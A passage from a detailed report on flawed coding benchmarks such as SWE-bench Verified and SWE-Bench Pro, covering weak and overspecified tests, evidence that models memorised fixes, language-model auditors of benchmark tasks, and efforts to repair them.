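In the first stage, GPT-5 reads the report, the reference fix and the original tests, and writes new tests. It then reviews them and makes any check that is too closely tied to the reference fix, such as one for an exact error message, more general. A separate program traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests don't run some of these lines, GPT-5 writes more tests to cover them.

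In the second stage, the model writes altered versions of the reference fix, called mutants, that are meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the report and whether it behaves differently from the reference fix. If a mutant is wrong but passes, GPT-5 writes a test to catch it. If a mutant is equivalent to the reference fix but fails, the test is too strict and GPT-5 loosens it. Without this loosening, the stronger tests could easily become overspecified.

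Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 systems on SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%), including at least one in 251 of the 500 tasks. Without the second stage, they caught wrong patches in only 198 tasks.

The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which the new tests required details specific to the reference fix. They corrected these tests by hand before calculating the 19.8%. Leaving out the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%, which is the safer figure.

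They also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error. In a conference presentation, Yu and colleagues reported 46% faulty logic, 29% incomplete fixes, 13% confusion between data types and 12% mishandled edge cases. None of these categories covers correct patches, so the sorting doesn't show how often the new tests reject a legitimate alternative fix.

Their main example is django-10973, whose report asks the developers to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The reference fix converts the password to text first, but 25 of the passing patches don't. The original test only tries a password that is already text, while the new test also tries a number, which makes those patches crash. Yu and colleagues say this violates the actual requirement, because the system call accepts only text. But the request, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords,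 and a developer could reasonably expect a password to be text. The PatchDiff researchers might well have put these patches among their undecided ones.

The methods give very different totals:

| Method | Passing patches on SWE-bench Verified | Wrong | How a difference becomes an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff and full test suites | 877 from three systems | About 11%, or 31% with all undecided cases | People read a sample of the patches |
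| UTBoost | 11,041 from 30 systems | 1% | Two people review each difference |
| SWE-ABS | The same 11,041 | 20%, or 15% without the 53 tasks | Models vote on mutants and people inspect the new tests |

UTBoost's 1% is too low, since running the projects' own tests alone caught 7.8% in the PatchDiff study. The other results are compatible with each other, although the systems differ. Probably between a tenth and a fifth of passing patches are wrong, and the share depends on how much an implementer should infer from a report.

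Harder tasks have the same problem. Yu and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and in 97 of those tasks (65%), at least one patch that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. They sampled only tasks that some system had solved, so the 65% isn't directly comparable with the 50% for SWE-bench Verified, which includes unsolved tasks. The result still suggests that tests from pull requests are weak in general.

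### Passing a task that should be impossible

Better tests would not reveal that a model remembered a fix, because a remembered fix can be identical to one the model worked out. A flawed task can help detect this if its test requires a name that appears in neither the report nor the code. The model can't work out that name, so a pass must have some other explanation.

A little probability makes the argument clearer. Let $r$ be the chance that a model passes if it remembers the fix, and $w$ the chance that it passes if it has never seen it. A pass multiplies the odds that the model remembers the fix by

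$$\frac{r}{w}.$$

Suppose $r$ is 95%. On an ordinary task with $w = 80\%$, the ratio is about 1.2, so a pass is almost no evidence of memory. On a task that requires an arbitrary name, $w$ might be 2%, and the ratio is nearly 50.

OpenAI describes one of the 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, django-14725. Its tests use a setting called `edit_only`, which Django introduced in version 4.1 and which the report doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the line "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2." The model then identified the code as a development version of Django 4.1 and inferred that the setting might not exist yet.

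Such passes may instead come from a lucky or conventional guess. Programmers choose names by habit, and models learn those habits. OpenAI accepts that some models might think of creating a function called `get_annotation` for pylint-4551, whose tests import that name. If a model would guess the required name 30% of the time, the ratio falls to about 3, and a single pass is only weak evidence of recall. The reviewers may also have been wrong to consider some of the 31 tasks almost impossible. People have made that mistake about other tasks where the existing code determines the correct fix.

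Guessing can't explain django-14725, because the model said which Django release the setting came from. It also doesn't explain all 31 passes very well. If they come from the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers found flawed, the model would have had to guess right on 38% of those tasks. That is possible if many of the names were conventional, but recall probably accounts for a good part of the passes. The model's reasoning on the other 30 would show which of them involved recall.

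OpenAI thinks GPT-5.2 learned about `edit_only` from Django's release notes. This kind of contamination is hard to prevent. A company can remove the benchmark's files from its training data, but the new setting also appears in later versions of Django, their documentation and discussions of them. A model that has learned current Django well will therefore have learned the answers to some tasks about older versions.

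### What models can recite

OpenAI looked for contamination more directly by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each task's description, fix and tests, and it had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details. One model judged how much new information each answer contained, and for the strongest cases another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

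All three models reproduced parts of some tasks, though the examples vary in strength:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** got only the task number, django-11099. It gave the substance of the report and the new username pattern, with the line numbers of the change. It could hardly have inferred these from a number.
- **GPT-5.2** got the number of another Django task and a phrase saying that the login code shouldn't query the database when the username is `None`. It produced the two lines that the reference fix adds, including a check for a missing password that the phrase doesn't mention.
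- **Claude Opus 4.5** got a short description of an Astropy task and quoted a comment and four lines of code that the pull request changed.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 output the exact reference fix, but the model put the two lines in a different place. Django's login function also accepts a username under another name, such as an email address. The reference fix looks for that username before checking whether anything is missing. GPT-5.2's version checks first, so it would reject anyone who logs in this way. The model evidently remembered the lines but not exactly how they worked.

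The Astropy example is weaker evidence of a remembered fix. The pull request deleted the lines that Claude quoted, so they were part of Astropy's public code before the fix. A model that had read an old version of Astropy but never the pull request could also quote them.

These examples show that models from three companies remember material related to the benchmark. They don't show how much of a score comes from memory, because GPT-5 searched for the worst cases, and a model may know a fix without using it. When OpenAI ran the same test on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

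### Knowing the project or knowing the answer

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tried to measure memorization across a whole benchmark. They gave models a project's name and an issue report, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed to change. An answer counted only if it exactly matched a file in the reference fix. OpenAI's o3 had the best result on SWE-bench Verified, at 76%. No model got above 53% on tasks from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, including NumPy and pandas, although the models had very likely seen those projects in training too.

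In another experiment, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the reference fix changes and asked models to rewrite them from the report and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in the answer matched the original (a token is a word or part of one). The overlap reached 35% on SWE-bench and at most 18% on other benchmarks.

A high score for naming files doesn't by itself show that a model remembers the fixes, because an experienced Django developer could also name the right file for many bugs. Some reports also mention the file, so Liang and colleagues computed accuracy again without reports that contain file paths or import lines. Their comparison with other projects is stronger evidence, but the 23-point gap could partly reflect how predictably each project arranges its files, or that models have read much more about Django than about some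 of the others. That would be knowledge of the project, which developers also have, rather than memory of the answer.

New tasks from the same projects can help separate familiarity with a project from memory of particular tasks. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports that the best system resolved 19.25% of its more recent issues, while a system with the same set-up resolved 43.2% on SWE-bench. The resolve rate was 22.96% for new tasks from SWE-bench's original projects and 18.89% for the rest, so familiarity with the projects seems to add only about 4 points. Memory of particular tasks might explain some of the much larger gap between the two benchmarks, but the new tasks may also be harder or more often unfair.

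Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, avoid that difficulty by keeping the tasks and disguising the code. They first showed models each report a piece at a time, and experts noted when an answer contained correct details that were not yet in the prompt. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. This includes answers that only named the right file or function, which again could come from knowledge of the project. On more than 18% of tasks, the models recalled parts of the patch or its tests, which is much stronger evidence that they had seen the fix.

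Chen and colleagues then reworded the reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. A program translated the agent's commands back into the original names, so the official tests still worked. These are the resolve rates:

| Model and tasks | Original code | Disguised code |
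|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the 300 tasks with most signs of recall | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 110 tasks newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% |

Renaming caused most of the drop in performance, and rewording the report made little or no difference. The agents mainly had more trouble navigating the code. In one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 and still produced the same patch. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) found a similar dependence on names in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. Disguising the file paths reduced the model's success at finding the right file from 62% to 42% on SWE-bench Lite.

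Misleading names would also slow down a human developer, so a lower score on disguised code doesn't prove that a model had memorised anything. The 110 newer tasks are meant to rule out this other explanation, because GPT-5.4 mini can't have seen their fixes, and its score on them stayed at 17.3%. But that is only 19 tasks. If the disguise had lowered the score by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved 14 or 15. A drop of four or five tasks could easily be hidden by chance, and Chen and colleagues ran this check on only one model.

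## Can language models do the screening?

Testing models on tasks newer than their training data can keep remembered fixes out of a score, but the new tasks also need screening, and people are slow at it. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) describes how seven software engineering researchers applied OpenAI's 2024 labels to 840 tasks from SWE-Gym. Two people labelled each task, usually in 20 to 40 minutes, and often needed up to two hours to get used to a new project. The work took 882 hours over seven weeks, and everyone reported burnout. The labels were also unreliable, since agreement never rose above 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, the minimum the researchers considered acceptable.

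Manual screening is too slow for collections that keep growing. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, built a program that collected 21,336 tasks from 3,468 Python projects and continues to add new ones. At the SWE-Gym team's rate of about 63 minutes per task, one person working full time would need about eleven years (22,400 hours) to screen them. The collection described in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* also adds recent issues and has the same problem.

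### Models that imitate OpenAI's annotators

Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, on OpenAI's published labels so that it could label new tasks itself. They then tested it on 413 examples that it hadn't seen:

| What the model judges | Bad according to people | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "fine" | Bad ones the model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 84 of 413 | 79% | 80% | 20% |
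| Tests | 180 of 413 | 67% | 56% | 42% |

The model was 79% accurate on reports, but a program that called every report clear would do slightly better, because most reports are clear. The model missed four out of five unclear reports. It learned more about judging tests than about judging reports, even though its accuracy on tests is lower.

Badertdinov and colleagues store the model's labels with each task and let users decide what to filter out. For example, the report for typedflow-68 contains little more than the complaints that the new syntax "doesn't work" and that a counter never goes up. The model gave it a 3, the worst label, but the task is still in the collection. The researchers selected 294 tasks for their public leaderboard by age, length, size and the model's estimate of difficulty. The published criteria don't include the model's labels for reports and tests. *SWE-rebench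 V2* (2026) filters tasks for quality during collection and adjusts the filter against human labels.

SPICE, the system that Oliva and colleagues built after their own attempt at labelling, uses general-purpose models without extra training. To judge a report, the model gets the report's text and a checklist drawn from OpenAI annotators' explanations for 20 tasks. To judge tests, it also gets the reference fix and a map of the codebase from Aider, a programming assistant. SPICE runs each question three times and takes the majority answer. Labelling 1,000 tasks costs about $5, compared with an estimated $100,000 for human annotators.

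On 110 tasks, SPICE's labels matched the majority of OpenAI's annotators 87.3% of the time for reports and 68.5% for tests. Each figure comes from a different model, the one that did best at that job. GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, was best at judging reports but agreed with the annotators on only 41.8% of the tests, so using it for both jobs would widen the gap.

Tests are harder to judge because the model has to understand a lot of code, whereas it can judge a report from the text alone. Part of the difference in agreement must also come from the rarity of unclear reports, as with SWE-rebench. The annotators agreed more on tests (an alpha of 0.41) than on reports (the paper gives both 0.21 and 0.24), so disagreement among them doesn't explain the difference.

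Oliva and colleagues also had people review SPICE's labels and explanations for 48 tasks. The reviewers accepted 93.5% of the labels for reports and 60% of those for tests, and noticed that SPICE tended to reject simple but valid tests. SPICE's three explanations agreed no better than chance for the test labels that reviewers rejected, compared with an agreement of 0.45 for those they accepted. Users can therefore treat conflicting explanations as a warning sign and send those tasks to a person.

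*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* puts SPICE through a harder test, with newer models and only those tasks on which all of OpenAI's annotators agreed. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the published rates imply that SPICE found all 18 unclear reports in a set of 300 but also flagged 81 clear ones. For the tests of 165 Python tasks, the rates imply these counts:

| Method, all with GPT-5.6 Luna | Bad tests found, out of 56 | Good tests wrongly flagged, out of 109 |
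|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 5 |
| Codex | 17 | 5 |
| SPICE | 50 | 26 |
| ExLabel | 52 | 23 |

The coding agents Claude Code and Codex could explore the whole codebase, but they still accepted most of the bad tests. SPICE did worse on tasks in seven other languages, where it wrongly flagged 47.6% of the good tests.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* proposes a system called ExLabel, which works through tasks that people have already labelled, compares its answers with theirs and writes down a lesson from each task. When it judges a new task, it looks up the three most relevant lessons, such as a warning against tests that demand exact wording. The results may slightly overstate how well ExLabel works, because the researchers had removed the tasks in which annotators accepted an exact error message missing from the report, including the Django task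 whose message follows from the existing code. A system that flags every exact message is therefore not penalised for doing so on this test set.

Wrongly flagging good tasks does less harm in training than in a benchmark of 500 tasks, because a training set can lose thousands of good tasks and still be useful. ExLabel discarded 3,276 of 5,000 tasks from SWE-rebench, many of them presumably good. A small model trained on solutions to the remaining tasks resolved 66.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.4% for the same model trained on solutions to all 5,000.

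### The Spec-Test Coverage Gap

The labels that SPICE imitates put tests that are too narrow and tests that are too broad on a single scale. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, look only for overspecified tests. They ask a model whether the evaluation tests would pass every correct fix that competent developers on the project might write after reading the report, without seeing the tests or the original fix.

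Only reasonable fixes count. A fix that handles the reporter's example but leaves the same bug in closely related cases doesn't qualify. The model answers with a score from 1 to 4, and the instructions illustrate each score with an invented example:

| Score | What the tests check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the report describes | The report says that clearing a queue leaves items behind, and the test checks that the queue is empty |
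| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer | The report says that 2.5 rounds to the wrong number, and the test also tries -2.5 |
| 3 | One valid choice among several | The report asks for a clear error, and the test demands one exact message |
| 4 | How the developers wrote the fix | The report says that saving a user crashes, and the test calls a private function and expects a question mark |

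Scores of 3 and 4 mean that some reasonable fix would fail the tests. Before scoring, the model lists everything the tests require and marks each requirement as settled by the report, settled by convention or existing code, or open. For each open requirement, it describes a reasonable fix that would fail or explains why there is none. The worst requirement determines the score. The model receives the report and the tests, but not the reference fix or the codebase.

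The django-16667 report describes a crash in `SelectDateWidget`, a form element for choosing a date. Submitting a very large number for the year, month or day crashes Django with an OverflowError. The report doesn't specify what the widget should return instead, but the test requires exactly "0-0-0". The widget already returns the user's submitted values for other invalid dates, so a developer could sensibly do the same here, which would stop the crash but fail the test.

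Aggarwal and Hu have two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, score every task, and they flag a task only if both models give it a 3 or 4. This should produce fewer false alarms and more misses than OpenAI's 2024 rule, which removed a task if it received a single severe label.

To measure both kinds of error without new labelling, Aggarwal and Hu collected 344 tasks for which there was already good evidence. They developed the instructions on 138 of them and ran the final version once on the other 206:

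| Tasks | Evidence about the tests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of SWE-bench Verified | All three annotators found the tests unfair and the report clear | 65 of 67 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, original versions | Other researchers later repaired the tests for being too narrow | 35 of 45 |
| SWE-bench Verified | All three annotators accepted the tests, and at least 90% of the top 30 systems pass with differing patches | 4 of 94 |

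The two models together caught 89% of the overspecified tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. They probably missed more in SWE-Bench Pro because its tasks come with lists of requirements and function names, so more of what the tests check appears to be specified.

Aggarwal and Hu then scored two whole benchmarks and flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). Scoring all the tasks in the study cost $94, or about 7 cents each.

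### How far can the 23% be trusted?

If the error rates from the validation sets apply to the whole benchmark, a short calculation gives the true share of overspecified tasks. Let $q$ be the share that the models flag, $r$ the share of overspecified tasks they catch and $f$ the share of fair tasks they wrongly flag. The true share is

$$\frac{q - f}{r - f} = \frac{0.234 - 0.04}{0.89 - 0.04} \approx 23\%.$$

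The misses and false alarms roughly cancel out, but the estimate depends heavily on $f$. Aggarwal and Hu measured $f$ on easy cases, namely tasks that three annotators had accepted and nearly every top system solves. If $f$ is 10%, which is within the margin of error, the estimate falls to 17%. If borderline tasks raise $f$ to 15%, it falls to 11%.

SWE-Bench Pro has no tasks whose tests are known to be fair, so nobody knows the two models' false-alarm rate on it. The 35% is also a little higher than OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of these tasks are broken for any reason. The models may be stricter than OpenAI's reviewers, or they may be wrong more often on this benchmark.

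The results of the top 30 systems on SWE-bench Verified support the flags. On average, 31% of the systems solve a flagged task and 88% solve an unflagged one. Harder tasks get more flags, but the gap is more than 50 percentage points even among tasks that OpenAI's annotators thought would take about the same time. Still, a low resolve rate doesn't show that the failing patches are correct.

### Regrading 2,186 failed patches

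To find out whether the tests had rejected correct patches, Aggarwal and Hu loosened them and graded the patches again:

1. They took the failed patches that the top 30 systems had published for the flagged tasks, and kept those that failed an evaluation test but no regression test. This gave 2,186 patches for 108 tasks.
2. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote each task's tests to accept other reasonable fixes. It had the report, the reference fix and the two models' explanations, but never saw the failed patches. It could decline if it thought the tests were fair.
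3. A program checked the new tests. At least one evaluation test still had to fail on the old code, the reference fix had to pass, and so did the patches that had passed before.
4. Aggarwal and Hu reran the failed patches with the new tests.

Claude loosened the tests for 93 tasks, typically by changing about 11 lines, and declined to do so for the other 15. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) now passed.

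Some of these patches are clearly correct. In django-11790, the bug is that the username field's HTML no longer includes the `maxlength` attribute. The original test passes only if Django stores the limit as the number 255. One patch stores it as the text "255", which produces the same HTML. With a test that checks the HTML, 22 of the 23 regraded patches pass.

But any test becomes easier to pass when somebody loosens it, so a high pass rate alone proves little. Aggarwal and Hu therefore repeated the procedure on 79 tasks that neither model had flagged:

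| Tasks and instructions | Tasks where Claude declined | Failed patches that now pass |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with the models' explanations | 15 of 108 | 61% |
| Flagged, without the explanations | 26 of 108 | 49% |
| Unflagged, and Claude has to loosen something | 1 of 79 | 29% |
| Unflagged, and Claude may decline | 79 of 79 | 0% |

The forced control, in which Claude had to loosen the tests of unflagged tasks, shows roughly how many patches pass just because the tests are weaker. Five tasks account for 96 of the 120 newly passing patches. Aggarwal and Hu read some of the patches for each of these tasks and found that, in four of them, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had rightly covered. On the remaining 74 tasks, 8% of the patches passed.

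When Claude could decline, it changed no tests in the unflagged tasks, although it had the same instructions as for the flagged tasks and was given no explanations. The 0% follows automatically, because a patch that failed the original tests will fail them again. This comparison therefore shows that Claude separates fair tests from unfair ones in the same way when it edits them as when it scores them, which isn't surprising, since Claude was one of the two models that had scored them. The forced control, where Claude couldn't decline, is better evidence about the patches.

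If all the newly passing patches counted as solutions, each of the top 30 systems would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 points. Aggarwal and Hu call these gains an upper bound because a patch may be wrong in the part that the new test no longer checks.

The forced control allows a rough correction. Suppose that a share $c$ of the 2,186 patches is correct and that all of these pass the loosened tests, while wrong patches pass 29% of the time, as in the control. Then

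$$c + 0.29\,(1 - c) = 0.61, \qquad c \approx 0.45.$$

That makes about 985 patches correct, or three-quarters of those that now pass. The gain falls to between 24 and 44 tasks per system. Using the 8% from the control tasks outside the top five instead, nearly all of the newly passing patches would be correct. The number could also be lower than 985, because Claude changed about twice as many lines in the flagged tasks as in the control tasks.

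The task pylint-4661 shows how loose a new test can be. The reporter asked for Pylint to stop storing data in its own folder in the user's home directory and to follow a standard that puts such data in `~/.local/share/`. The original test requires the cache directory instead, and none of the top 30 systems passes it. The new test accepts almost any full path that contains the name "pylint", so all 30 failed patches pass. At least one of them uses the location named in the report. But a patch that stored the data in `/tmp/pylint` would also pass, even though nothing in the report supports that location.

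The upper bound also covers only the tasks whose tests Claude loosened. The two models may have missed other overspecified tests, and the calculation doesn't count any correct patches that those tests rejected.

### Auditors that look for any kind of flaw

SPICE, PAIChecker and the method of Aggarwal and Hu each look for particular flaws. A general auditor instead reads all of a task's materials and reports anything that seems wrong. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran one such auditor, Auto Benchmark Audit, on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks in nine fields, including medicine and mathematics (*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*).

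Auto Benchmark Audit uses the coding agent Claude Code with Opus 4.7. One agent downloads the benchmark and converts every task to the same format. Another examines each task for flaws in the instructions, the computing environment or the grading. For every flaw, it must name the files that show the problem, explain the consequences and suggest a repair. It rates a flaw as major if the task is unsolvable and as minor if an expert could work around it. It found major flaws in 25.7% of all tasks and in 14.1% of the coding tasks.

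There is no complete list of real flaws to compare these results with, so the researchers relied on several partial checks. Two of these concern flaws that other people had already found:

- **Repairs by maintainers.** The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had proposed repairs for 21 flaws that the researchers could use. The auditor had found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches.
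- **OpenAI's examples.** It flagged both pylint-4551 and sympy-18199, the two tasks that OpenAI used to illustrate unfair tests, without searching the web.

The researchers also reviewed a sample of the auditor's findings. They confirmed 73% of 56 major flaws it reported across 12 benchmarks, and 23 of 25 (92%) from SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor had also read records of agents attempting the tasks. Because the second sample is small, the 95% interval for the 92% is wide, at about 75 to 98%.

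Reviewing flagged tasks reveals false alarms but not missed flaws. The comparison with the Terminal-Bench repairs shows that the auditor missed at least four of the 21 flaws. It also isn't very consistent. Across the benchmarks it audited both with and without records of agents' attempts, on average only 53% of the major flaws it found in the first audit turned up again in the second.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a similar auditor, BenchGuard, in which a language model estimates how likely each flaw is to be real. BenchGuard labels a flaw "confirmed" if the estimate is at least 80%. The label is misleading because nobody has checked the flaw at that point. According to the paper, the estimates are not calibrated and experts still have to decide.

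An auditor that flags every task catches all the bad ones without identifying what is wrong with any of them. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* (Park, 2026) therefore counts a detection only if the auditor names the actual flaw, judged against flaws that benchmark authors acknowledged when they released new versions. Counting any flag as a detection overstated the share of flaws found by up to 54 percentage points. With the stricter count, GPT-5.4 found 35 to 60% of the acknowledged flaws in SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench.

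Aggarwal and Hu count any flag on an overspecified task as a detection, so their 89% may be too high. The error is probably much smaller than 54 points because their models look for only one kind of flaw and rarely flag a fair test. They could check by comparing the models' explanations, which quote the offending lines, with the annotators' comments and the later repairs.

### Blind spots that models share

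Models that audit benchmarks were probably trained on much the same code as the models being tested. If a test requires an arbitrary detail that both would produce by default, the auditor may label it obvious, and the other model will pass. A human developer might well choose differently and fail, but the two models' results would agree and so would not reveal the problem.

The four false alarms in Aggarwal and Hu's validation may be cases where the models avoided this blind spot. The tests in those cases require details such as an exact error message or a certain order for a list without duplicates. Aggarwal and Hu count the flags as mistakes because the annotators had accepted the tests and nearly all the top systems pass them. But they instructed the models to flag any test that rejects a reasonable fix, even if most developers would choose what the test expects. By that standard, the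 flags may be right. Part of the evidence that the tests are fair is also that other models pass them, which depends on those models' habits.

Combining models from different companies helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 17 of the 94 fair tasks, and Claude alone wrongly flagged 4. Independent mistakes would overlap on less than one task on average, but GPT-6.1 Sol also flagged all four of Claude's. Claude alone would have produced the same 89% and 4% as the two models together, so the second model added nothing on these 206 tasks. It may be more useful on borderline tasks, since SWE-bench Verified has 87 tasks that only one of the two models flagged.

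An auditing model may also have memorized the fix during training. It can then treat a detail that the report leaves open as the natural choice, much as an annotator does after reading the pull request first. When Aggarwal and Hu showed the models the reference fix, 5 of 138 verdicts changed, compared with 6 when they simply repeated the experiment. This is reassuring if the models hadn't memorized the fixes, but if they had, showing them the fixes would make little difference anyway. Repeating the comparison on tasks newer than both models would help separate the two explanations.

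Some blind spots differ between models. Park found that when GPT-5.4 could run a benchmark's grading program, it tended to attribute failures to its own code rather than to the benchmark. Gemini mostly avoided this mistake. An auditor like GPT-5.4 would therefore fail to flag tests that reject its correct patches.

Other kinds of evidence depend less on a model's reading of the task. Stanford AI Lab's *fantastic bugs* looks for unusual patterns in which models get a question right, such as weak models answering correctly while strong ones fail. Combined with a first check by a language model, this method led experts to flawed questions with a precision of up to 84% across nine benchmarks. But it can't detect an arbitrary requirement that every model meets by habit, because the results look normal.

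People can find such requirements if they also read tasks that the models accepted. Aggarwal and Hu left 383 tasks in SWE-bench Verified unflagged. At half an hour per task, one person could read a random 100 of them in about 50 hours and directly estimate how many overspecified tests the models missed.

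## Is it better to repair flawed tasks or to remove them?

Once a person or a model has found an unfair task, the benchmark's maintainers can drop it, loosen its tests, or rewrite the report to cover what the tests check. OpenAI dropped two-thirds of its sample when it made SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI preferred to rewrite reports when it built the successor, SWE-Bench Pro. About a year later, its researchers had to repair many of the tasks again.

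Dropping tasks costs less precision than one might expect. If a model solves about half of $n$ tasks, the 95% margin of error on its score is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}},$$

which is 3.6 points for the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and 4.3 points if 30% of them go. The bigger cost is that the remaining tasks are less typical of real work. Brand and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, made this point about SWE-bench Verified, which covers only problems with a clearly written issue and an unambiguous solution. Scale AI's researchers had the same worry. On the benchmark's web page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, they list the removal of ambiguous issues as a fault of earlier benchmarks and explain that their experts refine such issues instead.

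### How SWE-Bench Pro's builders filled in the reports

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The 731 public tasks come from 11 open-source projects. The rest are private, including 276 from code that Scale AI bought from startups. The researchers left out very small changes, so the average reference fix changes 107 lines in four files.

Tasks mined from pairs of consecutive commits, rather than from issues, may start with hardly any report. One commit in a contacts application has the title "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)" and no description. For this task, a person wrote a full bug report about address book files that the application can't import, with steps to reproduce the failure and a list of the fields the importer has to keep.

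The instruction that the model gets has up to three parts:

- **The problem statement** looks like an ordinary issue. People rewrote it from the commit, the pull request and the original issue, and added missing information.
- **The requirements** list behaviour that the tests check. If a test looks for an exact log message, a requirement quotes that message.
- **The interface** gives the names, locations, inputs and outputs of new or changed functions that the tests call. Tasks that don't need one leave it out.

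People also checked the evaluation tests and removed any that were irrelevant to the task or too broad. The added interfaces and requirements address the flaws that made pylint-4551 and scikit-learn-14520 unfair. An interface would have specified the function name `get_annotation`, and a requirement would have quoted the deprecation warning.

One of Deng and colleagues' examples comes from Open Library, a project to make a web page for every published book. The problem statement asks for Google Books as a backup source when Amazon has no data on a book. A developer could build this in many ways, but the other two parts of the instruction allow far fewer. The new code goes in `scripts/affiliate_server.py`, and three of its functions are named `fetch_google_book`, `process_google_book` and `stage_from_google_books`. The program should query Google Books only if the request sets two particular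 options, and it must log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one match.

A model with this instruction no longer has to decide how to divide up the work, where to put it or what to do with awkward results. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark measures how well models implement a fix after getting significant details, rather than how well they resolve ambiguity.

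Deng and colleagues also measured how much the details matter by giving two models the problem statement alone. GPT-5's pass rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%, a loss of about two-thirds for each. They attribute the drop to the tests, which reject good solutions that use other names or structures. That must be part of the explanation, but models without the requirements also have to work out more of the solution themselves, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Someone could separate them by reading the failed patches and counting those that did what the problem statement asked. The result is also hard to reconcile with a statement elsewhere in the paper that agents should be able to solve each task from the problem statement alone.

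### OpenAI's audit of July 2026

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. By then, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks was already far above its initial 23.3%, and it reached 80.3% eight months after that first score. In July, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

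An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In the first, agents based on its Codex system investigated each task several times by exploring the project's code, running tests and studying the failed attempts. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. In the second, five experienced software engineers formed an opinion of each task from the problem statement, the tests and the reference fix before they saw the filter's analysis.

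The agent review ended with 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers' review with 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. It sorted the flaws into four types:

| Flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand details of the implementation that the instruction doesn't give, so correct patches fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests check a requirement that the instruction leaves out and nobody could reasonably infer |
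| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete patches pass |
| Misleading prompt | The instruction points towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests |

Overly strict tests are often hard to distinguish from an underspecified prompt, because in both cases the tests require something the prompt doesn't mention. Which one a reviewer blames depends on whether they would fix the task by loosening the tests or by adding a sentence to the prompt. This may be one reason the engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in only 74% of cases.

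The reviews also differed on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose them as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%. The agents may have found fewer because they relied partly on failed attempts, and weak tests don't cause attempts to fail.

The 30% figure is uncertain for two reasons. Nobody rechecked the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. OpenAI also doesn't report mixing any of those tasks in with the 286, which would have shown how often the engineers call a sound task broken. The engineers rejected 87% of the tasks they saw, and they may have been quick to find fault if they knew that the filter had flagged every one.

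Still, the result is surprising because Scale AI had paid people to write out what each test requires. These writers left out some requirements even though they had the reference fix and the tests.

### The repairs in SWE-Bench Pro V2

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a repaired version of the 731 public tasks, which Scale AI and Reflection AI released in October. The researchers used two audits to find tasks that needed attention.

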